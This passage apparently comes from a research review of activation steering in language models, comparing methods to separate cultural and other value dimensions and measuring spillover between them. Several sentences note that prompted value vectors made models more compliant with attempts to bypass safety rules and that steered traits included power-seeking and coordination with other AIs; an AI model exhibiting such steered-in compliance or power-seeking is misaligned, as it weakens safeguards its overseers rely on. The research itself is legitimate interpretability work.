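Dang and colleagues' models moved along smooth curves as the steering strength increased. A model that switched from one kind of person to another might be expected to jump instead. But each map position is an average over 300 dilemmas, so many small jumps at different strengths would also look like a curve. Plotting the dilemmas one by one would show whether answers about God and answers about homosexuality switch at the same strength.

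The simplest way to look for packages is to start the model from several profiles, including some where secular and self-expression values don't go together, and add the same secular vector each time. If the sideways movement were the same from Russia, Mexico and Denmark, we wouldn't need packages to explain it. Dang and colleagues' hybrid experiments come close to this test, since they add vectors to four national profiles. Qwen's path changed direction, as we would expect if there were packages, but Gemma's showed no clear change. Hybrid 1 uses the same vector for every country, so it already contains most of the data for this comparison.

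### What post-training leaves within reach

After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further to give answers that people prefer. This post-training could link two values by favouring one combination of them and making it hard to steer the model towards the others.

The usual objective for training on preferences rewards good answers and penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour. Its ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on the reward $r$:

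$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for straying from the original model. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and raters prefer one of them by half a point of reward. With $\beta = 2$, the trained model gives the preferred answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, that rises to more than 99%, so a mild preference among raters almost eliminates the other answer.

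In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied the consequences with CDEval, the set of two-option questions on Hofstede's dimensions. They trained 12 copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one for each pole of the six dimensions. For example, one copy learned to prefer individualist answers and another to prefer collectivist ones. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the others, out of the training set.

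At several points in training, they instructed the copies to answer according to one pole and then the other. They counted a question as steerable only if the copy followed both instructions. The copies were highly steerable at first but became less so as training went on, including on the unseen topics. Eventually the copies gave the trained answer whichever pole the prompt asked for. The same thing happened, but later in training, when the copies could answer in their own words.

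The models had mostly lost the ability to identify which option expressed the opposite view, rather than identifying it and not choosing it. In the final copies of Llama-3.1, recognition and steerability were both close to zero. The researchers briefly trained these copies to match each option with the view it expressed. Both scores rose above 90%, while the models largely kept their trained preferences. The recognition prompts are worded almost the same as the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may come from practice with the format.

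This evidence concerns movement along one dimension, so it doesn't directly explain spillover. It is relevant because the models Dang and colleagues steered start out very secular and very self-expressive. If post-training moved them there and strengthened both preferences, anything that weakened its influence would lower both scores at once. The two values would then appear coupled because the models were reversing the shift that post-training had caused.

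Dierking and colleagues could test part of this by running their existing individualist copies on the questions about power distance and the other dimensions, which would show how much training on one value changes the rest. In a small experiment with a different training objective, they rewarded one pole of one dimension while keeping the mix of opinions on another near a chosen target. They succeeded to some extent on both in the two settings they tried, so training doesn't have to move two cultural dimensions together.

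Post-training also leaves a model with more than one way to express a value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values that models express by default with those they express on instruction. They collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, with and without a system prompt that told the model to hold one of Schwartz's ten values. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify which answers expressed the value, then averaged the difference in activations separately for each condition.

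The default and prompted vectors for a value overlapped, and both could steer the model. Prompted vectors had a stronger effect, while default vectors gave more varied answers. Han and colleagues isolated what was unique to each vector by subtracting the part that pointed along the other. What remained of the prompted vectors made the models follow instructions more readily, even in translation and in attempts to bypass safety rules.

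Every prompted answer came with an instruction to express the value, so sorting the answers by whether they expressed it also sorts them by whether the model followed the instruction. This is one way that a manner of responding gets into a value vector. The coupling Dang and colleagues see with country prompts may therefore have a different cause from the coupling they see with vectors, even if both look like the same diagonal on the map.

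If post-training were the main cause, a model should have much less spillover before post-training than after. Running the same dilemmas on the base and post-trained versions of an open model would test this. Abootorabi and colleagues found that instruction tuning made the arrangement of Qwen's value vectors less like Schwartz's circle, but that could mean more spillover or less.

### Which explanations survive for cultural values

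Much of this evidence comes from research on topics other than cultural values. Chang and colleagues studied writing style, Kocielnik and colleagues studied risk-taking, and the contrast between averaging and regression comes from research on personality. Dierking and colleagues used cultural dimensions, but measured movement along only one at a time. For the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, most of the direct evidence still comes from Dang and colleagues' experiments with three small models.

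Those experiments rule out some simple explanations. Vector extraction can't explain coupling under prompts, if that coupling is as strong as Dang and colleagues imply. A model that only copied the correlation between national averages would show less spillover than the experiments found. Co-occurrence in text could still explain the rest, because views on religion and sexuality may be more closely correlated among people who write about them online than they are across countries.

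Other explanations remain hard to separate. The explanation based on associations between opinions and the one based on packages of opinions both predict diagonal movement when a model starts in the secular, self-expressive corner, as all three unsteered models do. A general preference for permissive answers could come from training text, so finding one wouldn't rule out co-occurrence. Post-training could have strengthened either effect, but measuring by how much would require ratios for the same models before post-training.

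The spillover probably has more than one cause, and the mix may differ between models. If it all came from the training text, we would still need to explain why adding a country profile helped Llama so much more than Gemma or Qwen. The printer dilemmas would be an easy place to start, because they need only new questions and the existing vectors.

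## Methods for separating the dimensions

Even if every available vector causes spillover, independent control may still be possible. Suppose that vector 1 makes a model 1.0 unit more secular and 0.8 units more self-expressive, while vector 2 makes it 0.7 units more secular and 1.0 unit more self-expressive. To make the model one unit more secular without changing self-expression, someone can add 2.27 times the first vector and subtract 1.82 times the second:

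$$2.27\,(1.0,\ 0.8) - 1.82\,(0.7,\ 1.0) \approx (1,\ 0)$$

If vector 2 instead makes the model 0.85 units more secular, the weights become 3.13 and −2.5. In general, if the two vectors have entanglement ratios $p$ and $q$ and all their effects are positive, the weights are

$$\frac{1}{1-pq} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{-p}{1-pq}$$

The weights grow without limit as $pq$ approaches 1, the point at which both vectors move the model along the same line. If both ratios were 0.77, Gemma's average in Dang and colleagues' experiments, the weights would be 2.46 and −1.89. Vectors usually applied at a strength of 0.2 would then have strengths of 0.49 and −0.38. The first is already close to the strength at which steering levelled off.

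Large weights can also damage the text. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the combined push is 2.9 times as long as either vector in the first case and 4.0 times as long in the second. If the vectors overlap, they partly cancel and the push is shorter.

Larger weights also amplify measurement errors. Suppose the side effect of vector 1 is 0.9 but was measured as 0.8. The first pair of weights then leaves 0.23 units of spillover, and the second leaves 0.31. These calculations are also valid only if the effects of the two vectors add up, which stops being true when the answers are close to certain.

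### Correcting for overlapping directions

The calculation above needs each vector's measured effect on the answers. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the angles between the vectors, which can be calculated without steering the model.

Researchers studied four values that come up in discussions of climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. For each value, they ran 1,255 questions through the model twice, once with a persona that emphasises the value and once with a neutral prompt, and averaged the difference in activations. They used this average as the value's direction $d_i$ and scaled it to length one.

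The Gram matrix $G$ contains the dot product of every pair of directions:

$$G_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$$

For directions of length one, these are the cosines. In Llama-3.2-3B, social justice and future generations have a cosine of 0.87, so a push of 1 along the first direction also moves the activation 0.87 along the second. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues multiply the requested changes $w$ by the inverse of the matrix:

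$$\alpha = G^{-1}w$$

With only these two directions, a request for social justice alone is $w = (1, 0)$, and the formula gives strengths of 4.11 and −3.58. The activation then moves $4.11 - 0.87 \times 3.58 \approx 1$ along the social justice direction and $0.87 \times 4.11 - 3.58 \approx 0$ along the other direction. This separation is exact at the layer where the researchers add the vectors, but later layers can still mix the effects.

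The four directions overlap mainly because they share one large component. Pan and colleagues write that it accounts for 70.8% of the variance among the directions, but their detailed results give 76.7% for this model, which is consistent with the cosines they report. They interpret the component as a general tendency to "be opinionated". It could equally be a tendency to follow persona prompts, since every direction comes from comparing a persona prompt with a neutral one. Han and colleagues found a similar instruction-following component in their prompted value vectors.

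To test the correction, the researchers steered the model toward one value at a time on 200 questions. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and judged which put more emphasis on each of the four values. A result of 50% for a value means that steering did not change its emphasis on average.

| Averaged directions, Llama-3.2-3B | Target value | Other three values | Difference |
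|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

Pan and colleagues' main measure, the difference, more than doubled, but most of the improvement came from lowering the other values. For independent control, those should stay at 50%. The uncorrected directions kept them there on average, while the corrected ones lowered them by about as much as they raised the target. Averaging over three values can hide changes in opposite directions, so the uncorrected directions may have shifted individual values more than the average shows. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, because the answers had a length limit and a longer passage on justice leaves less room for economics.

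A smaller test with stronger steering gives better support for the method. At the highest strength, the uncorrected directions gave 74.4% for the target and 62.7% for the other values, while the corrected directions gave 80.0% and 47.3%, which is close to separate control. However, this test used only 20 questions, and at the strength used in the main experiment, its figures for both the target and the other values were much higher than the main experiment's.

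The correction can also weaken the intended effect. Measured by individual judge votes, steering toward future generations scored 55.0% without the correction and 50.9% with it, leaving almost no effect. The score for steering toward social justice rose from 52.7% to 59.4% with the correction.

The gains were smaller in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correction widened the gap between target and other values by 4.7 points for averaged directions. Pan and colleagues report two sets of results for Llama-3.1-8B, in which the correction added between 2.4 and 4.4 points or between 0.4 and 2.8 points, depending on the type of direction. The correction mattered more when there were more values. With eight or ten values in Llama-3.2-3B, uncorrected steering raised the other values more than the target, while corrected steering still raised the target more.

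Telling the model to emphasise a value worked about as well as corrected steering. Instruction produced a difference of 16.9 points, and corrected steering produced 14.0. Combining the two, after adjusting the strength, produced a difference of 27.7 points.

Pan and colleagues also tried to include measured effects on the answers, as in the two-vector example. They steered at very small strengths and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 10. The estimated effects were around 0.01 points and varied so much between questions that the resulting weights were useless. This approach might work better on the Inglehart–Welzel map, because Dang and colleagues' scoring uses the probabilities of two letters, which can show much smaller changes than a judge's score. Researchers could also measure the effects at the strength they plan to use.

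A result from Pan and colleagues also bears on whether it matters how a vector is computed. They trained classifiers to detect which values a question involves and steered with the classifiers' directions. These directions were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.21. The researchers describe them as having no real effect on behaviour, but in Llama-3.2-3B they did as well without correction as the uncorrected averaged directions, with a difference of 5.8 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 0.1.

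### Giving each trait its own coordinate

Bhandari and colleagues replaced their personality vectors with perpendicular ones, with little effect on spillover. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, keep the original vectors and change the coordinates that describe the activation. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the range of strengths over which each vector works, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1.
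2. Write the activation as an amount of each steering vector plus a remainder that the vectors can't produce.
3. Set each amount to the desired level and leave the remainder alone.
4. Convert the result back into an ordinary activation.

For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a cosine of 0.8. The activation $(2, 0.6)$ is 1.2 times the first vector plus 1 times the second. Setting the first amount to 2 changes the activation to $(2.8, 0.6)$ and leaves the second amount at 1.

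However, the activation has moved by $(0.8, 0)$, straight along the first vector, just as it does in ordinary steering. If someone wants to change only one trait, this method can change how far the activation moves but not the direction, so it can't remove spillover that the vector itself causes. Pan and colleagues' correction would instead move the activation along $(0.6, -0.8)$, at right angles to the second vector.

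The new coordinates are more useful for setting two traits at once, because the result is the same whichever trait is set first. Without them, setting the second trait partly undoes the first.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B Chat on traits such as power-seeking, wealth-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. They measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of another. For pairs of traits with strongly overlapping vectors, the average standard deviation fell from 1.51 with ordinary steering to 0.83 with their full method.

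Most of that improvement seems to come from setting levels instead of adding a fixed push. When the researchers set levels one after the other in the original coordinates, the figure was 0.98 for the first trait they set and 0.36 for the second, an average of 0.67. The variation in wealth-seeking as they changed myopia also fell from 0.57 to 0.22, although those two vectors were already almost perpendicular.

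The hardest case was a model that should be warm without being sycophantic, that is, without telling users whatever they want to hear. These are the scores:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy down only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Sycophancy down, warmth up, ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Sycophancy down, warmth up, new method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The new method recovered 13 points of warmth without making the model more sycophantic. Warmth still ended 18.5 points below its original level, even though the researchers were trying to raise it. They suspect their training texts caused the shortfall, because some contained both traits and very few were warm without being sycophantic.

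### Rewriting the contrasting answers

If the texts cause the overlap, better texts might remove it. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VIAS* with 21 workplace values, including innovation, confidentiality and integrity. Most scenarios in their dataset involve several of these values.

The first set of vectors came from comparing answers that uphold all the relevant values with answers that violate all of them. This produced almost the same vector for every value, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 in three models. A vector for innovation built this way mostly distinguishes compliant answers from non-compliant ones.

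VIAS, short for value-isolating activation steering, changes one value at a time:

1. Ask the model to respond to a scenario while upholding all the relevant values.
2. Ask again with the same prompt, leaving out one value.
3. Keep the pair only if a judge model finds that the first response complies with that value and the second doesn't, and that both comply with at least half of the others.
4. Average the difference in activations over the remaining pairs.

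Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, Mittal and colleagues kept the ones that passed these checks, which left 384 for Qwen2.5-7B, 753 for Phi-3.5-mini and 803 for Mistral-7B. The average absolute cosine fell to 0.09 in Qwen, 0.45 in Phi and 0.10 in Mistral.

Some of that drop may be noise. Qwen has only about 18 pairs per value, and random variation in such small samples pushes vectors toward right angles with each other whether or not the texts isolate a value.

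The researchers then steered toward individual values and compared the average change in the target with the average size of the changes in the others. In Phi, the target improved 0.45 times as much as the other values changed, an entanglement ratio of about 2.2. The measure is harsh because it counts random changes in the other values, in either direction, as side effects, and there were only 16 scenarios per value. Even so, steering clearly failed in Qwen and Mistral, where compliance with the target value fell.

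Another comparison supports the same conclusion. If the vectors controlled separate values, using only those relevant to a scenario should work better than combining all of them. With the same weighting method, using only the relevant vectors raised the share of fully compliant responses by 2.0 points in Mistral but lowered it by 1.7 in Qwen and 1.0 in Phi.

When the prompt also listed the relevant values, VIAS raised the share of responses that complied with every value from 67.4% to 69.6% in Qwen, from 72.1% to 75.2% in Mistral and from 60.5% to 72.6% in Phi. Only the increase in Phi was statistically significant. These results come from one combined vector for all scenarios, so they don't test whether the values are separate.

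For cultural values, researchers could control the texts more strictly than VIAS does. They could write four answers to each dilemma, one for each combination of secular or traditional with self-expressive or survival-oriented. In the holiday dilemma, for example, the secular and self-expressive answer might let employees choose their own days off, while the secular and survival-oriented answer might have the company fix non-religious dates for everyone. Averaging over all four answers would remove the correlation between the two values in the texts, but not any correlation the model has learned.

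### Editing individual neurons

A steering vector usually changes every number in an activation. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeVA, a method that targets the ten basic Schwartz values and changes only a small share of the model's neurons.

Part of each layer is a network whose output is a sum over neurons:

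$$F = \sum_k m_k v_k$$

Neuron $k$ always contributes the same vector $v_k$, but its activation $m_k$ depends on the text. For each value, Yang and colleagues train a classifier on 100 pairs of texts and take its direction in activation space. They calculate the cosine $s_k$ between this direction and each neuron's vector, then keep roughly the 3% of neurons with the largest cosines, positive or negative. While the model generates an answer, they change the activations of those neurons:

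$$m_k' = m_k\,\bigl(1 + \text{sign}(m_k)\,\text{sign}(s_k)\,\beta\bigr)$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the edit raises the activation of a neuron with a positive cosine from 2 to 3.8. An activation of −2 in the same neuron works against the value, so the edit shrinks it to −0.2. For neurons with negative cosines, the edit shrinks positive activations and amplifies negative ones.

The researchers compared NeVA with ConVA, which adds a separate vector for each value. GPT-4.1-mini judged how often the answers favoured each value. To measure leakage from value $i$ to value $j$, they divided any increase in $j$ by the increase that steering toward $j$ itself achieves:

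$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\max(\Delta_{i \to j},\ 0)}{\Delta_{j \to j}}$$

If steering toward achievement raises the power score by 10 points, and steering toward power raises the same score by 40, the leakage is 0.25. Across all pairs in Llama-3-8B, the average leakage was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA.

NeVA shifts the other values less relative to its effect on the target value, but not necessarily less in absolute terms. The ratio divides leakage by the target effect, and NeVA's target effect is larger. In one test, ConVA raised the share of answers favouring achievement from 6% to 28%, while NeVA raised it to 52%. If those gains of 22 and 46 points were typical, the average leakage would be about 15 points for ConVA and 18 for NeVA. Comparing the methods at strengths that produce the same target effect would show which is more selective.

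The measure also ignores decreases. A method could cut support for tradition by 30 points while steering toward achievement and still have zero leakage between the two. Yang and colleagues can therefore show only that other values rise less, not that they stay the same.

Most of NeVA's leakage stayed within the same broad group of values, such as from achievement to power, which Abootorabi and colleagues would count in its favour. But sparsity alone doesn't separate values, since their sparse-autoencoder steering matched the Schwartz circle about as well as ordinary vectors did.

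Two other results are encouraging. Editing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, a control that Dang and colleagues did not include. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 65.7% to 64.1%, the same as with ConVA.

### Learning to steer several traits

Other methods train the steering itself to handle several traits. Mittal and colleagues and Ogasawara and colleagues describe three:

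- MAT-Steer learns a vector for each trait, with a penalty that pushes the vectors toward right angles, and learns which tokens to steer.
- MSRS gives each trait its own set of directions and adds a set that all the traits share.
- K-Steering trains one non-linear classifier for all the traits and moves the activation in whichever direction most improves the classifier's result.

K-Steering's direction can change with the activation, unlike a fixed vector, which could help if the model has learned packages of values.

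The available comparison gives little evidence about which method separates traits best. Ogasawara and colleagues compared their method with MAT-Steer's published results on truthfulness, toxicity and social bias. MAT-Steer improved the three scores by 8.5 to 12.0 points, and their method improved them by 6.0 to 15.5. But they couldn't reproduce MAT-Steer's data split, and the unsteered models started from very different scores (48.1% and 89.0% on toxicity). The goal was also to improve all three traits at once, so the test couldn't detect unwanted movement. In the same test, scores were 1.0 to 5.5 points lower when Ogasawara and colleagues set levels in their new coordinates than when they set them in the original ones.

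### Forecasting side effects

Researchers may not need to separate every value if they can predict which ones a steering vector will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects for 67 behaviours of AI assistants, including conciseness, initiative and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each behaviour they could steer reliably, they generated answers at five steering strengths and had another model score all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. They then fitted a line to each behaviour's scores against steering strength. The slopes form a cross-effect matrix, in which each row gives the effects of one vector on every behaviour. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

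Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disruption can't explain the effects.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Answers at one end were longer, showed more initiative and explained more, while those at the other end were terse. The cultural vectors could contain a similar pattern, but scoring only the letters A and B would not show whether a secular vector also makes a model's answers longer.

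Side effects were often asymmetric. When two behaviours affected each other significantly, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

A cosine can't capture this asymmetry, because it is the same for A and B as for B and A. Cosines between the steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

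The asymmetry is also a problem for corrections based on the Gram matrix. Suppose vector A raises A by 1 and B by 0.5, while vector B raises B by 1 and lowers A by 0.3. Raising A alone then takes 0.87 of vector A minus 0.43 of vector B, but raising B alone takes 0.87 of vector B plus 0.26 of vector A. The Gram matrix and its inverse are symmetric, so with two vectors the correction must either add the other vector in both cases or subtract it in both, which makes one of the side effects worse.

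To forecast side effects without steering, Ong and colleagues use between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model. From these they learn two things:

- a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which estimates the behaviour's score from the activation at a late layer
- a matrix $W$, which estimates the activation at that layer from the activation at the layer where they would add the vector

The forecast for the effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

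$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

Unlike a cosine, this measure partly accounts for how the layers in between change the vector, and it can differ between $i \to j$ and $j \to i$.

For held-out vectors, the forecasts had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosines. Repeating the measurements with different prompts gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecasts could still improve a lot. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecasts got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These figures cover only the behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, between 37 and 46 of the 67.

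The method was worse at predicting the size of the effects. Some behaviours change easily whichever vector is used, and each behaviour's average sensitivity was a better predictor of the largest effects than the method's forecast.

Forecasting would save little work for two cultural axes, since measuring both vectors on Dang and colleagues' 300 test dilemmas takes little effort. It would be more useful for choosing which of many other behaviours to check, such as whether a secular vector also makes a model less cautious or less willing to refuse harmful requests.

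### The methods side by side

The remaining spillover in the next table comes from different measures, so the figures can't rank the methods.

| Study | What it separates | Models | Remaining spillover | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Overlapping directions | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | In the 3B model, other values fall to 42.9% (50% is no change) | Rises from 55.2% to 56.8% on average, but nearly disappears for future generations |
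| Ogasawara and colleagues | Amounts of each steering vector | Llama 2 7B, Qwen 3 8B | Warmth ends 18.5 points below its original level | Same reduction in sycophancy as with ordinary vectors |
| Mittal and colleagues | Values in the contrasting texts | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini | In Phi, other values change about 2.2 times as much as the target | Target gets worse in Qwen and Mistral |
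| Yang and colleagues | Neurons linked to each value | Llama-3-8B; target effects also in Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B | Average leakage of 0.402, counting increases only | Stronger than ConVA |

None of the main experiments in these studies, or in Ong and colleagues' study, steers individualism or either axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. NeVA comes closest, because Schwartz's tradition and conformity resemble the traditional end of the vertical axis, and self-direction partly overlaps with both individualism and self-expression. Dang and colleagues' hybrid steering lowered the entanglement ratio on the map itself, but they designed it to imitate countries rather than to separate the axes.

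The two-vector calculation would take the least work to try on the map. Dang and colleagues could measure the effects of their two vectors on half of the test dilemmas, calculate the weights for a purely secular shift, and check the result on the other half. If self-expression still changed, they could find out whether the weights were wrong or the vectors' effects were no longer additive at those strengths.
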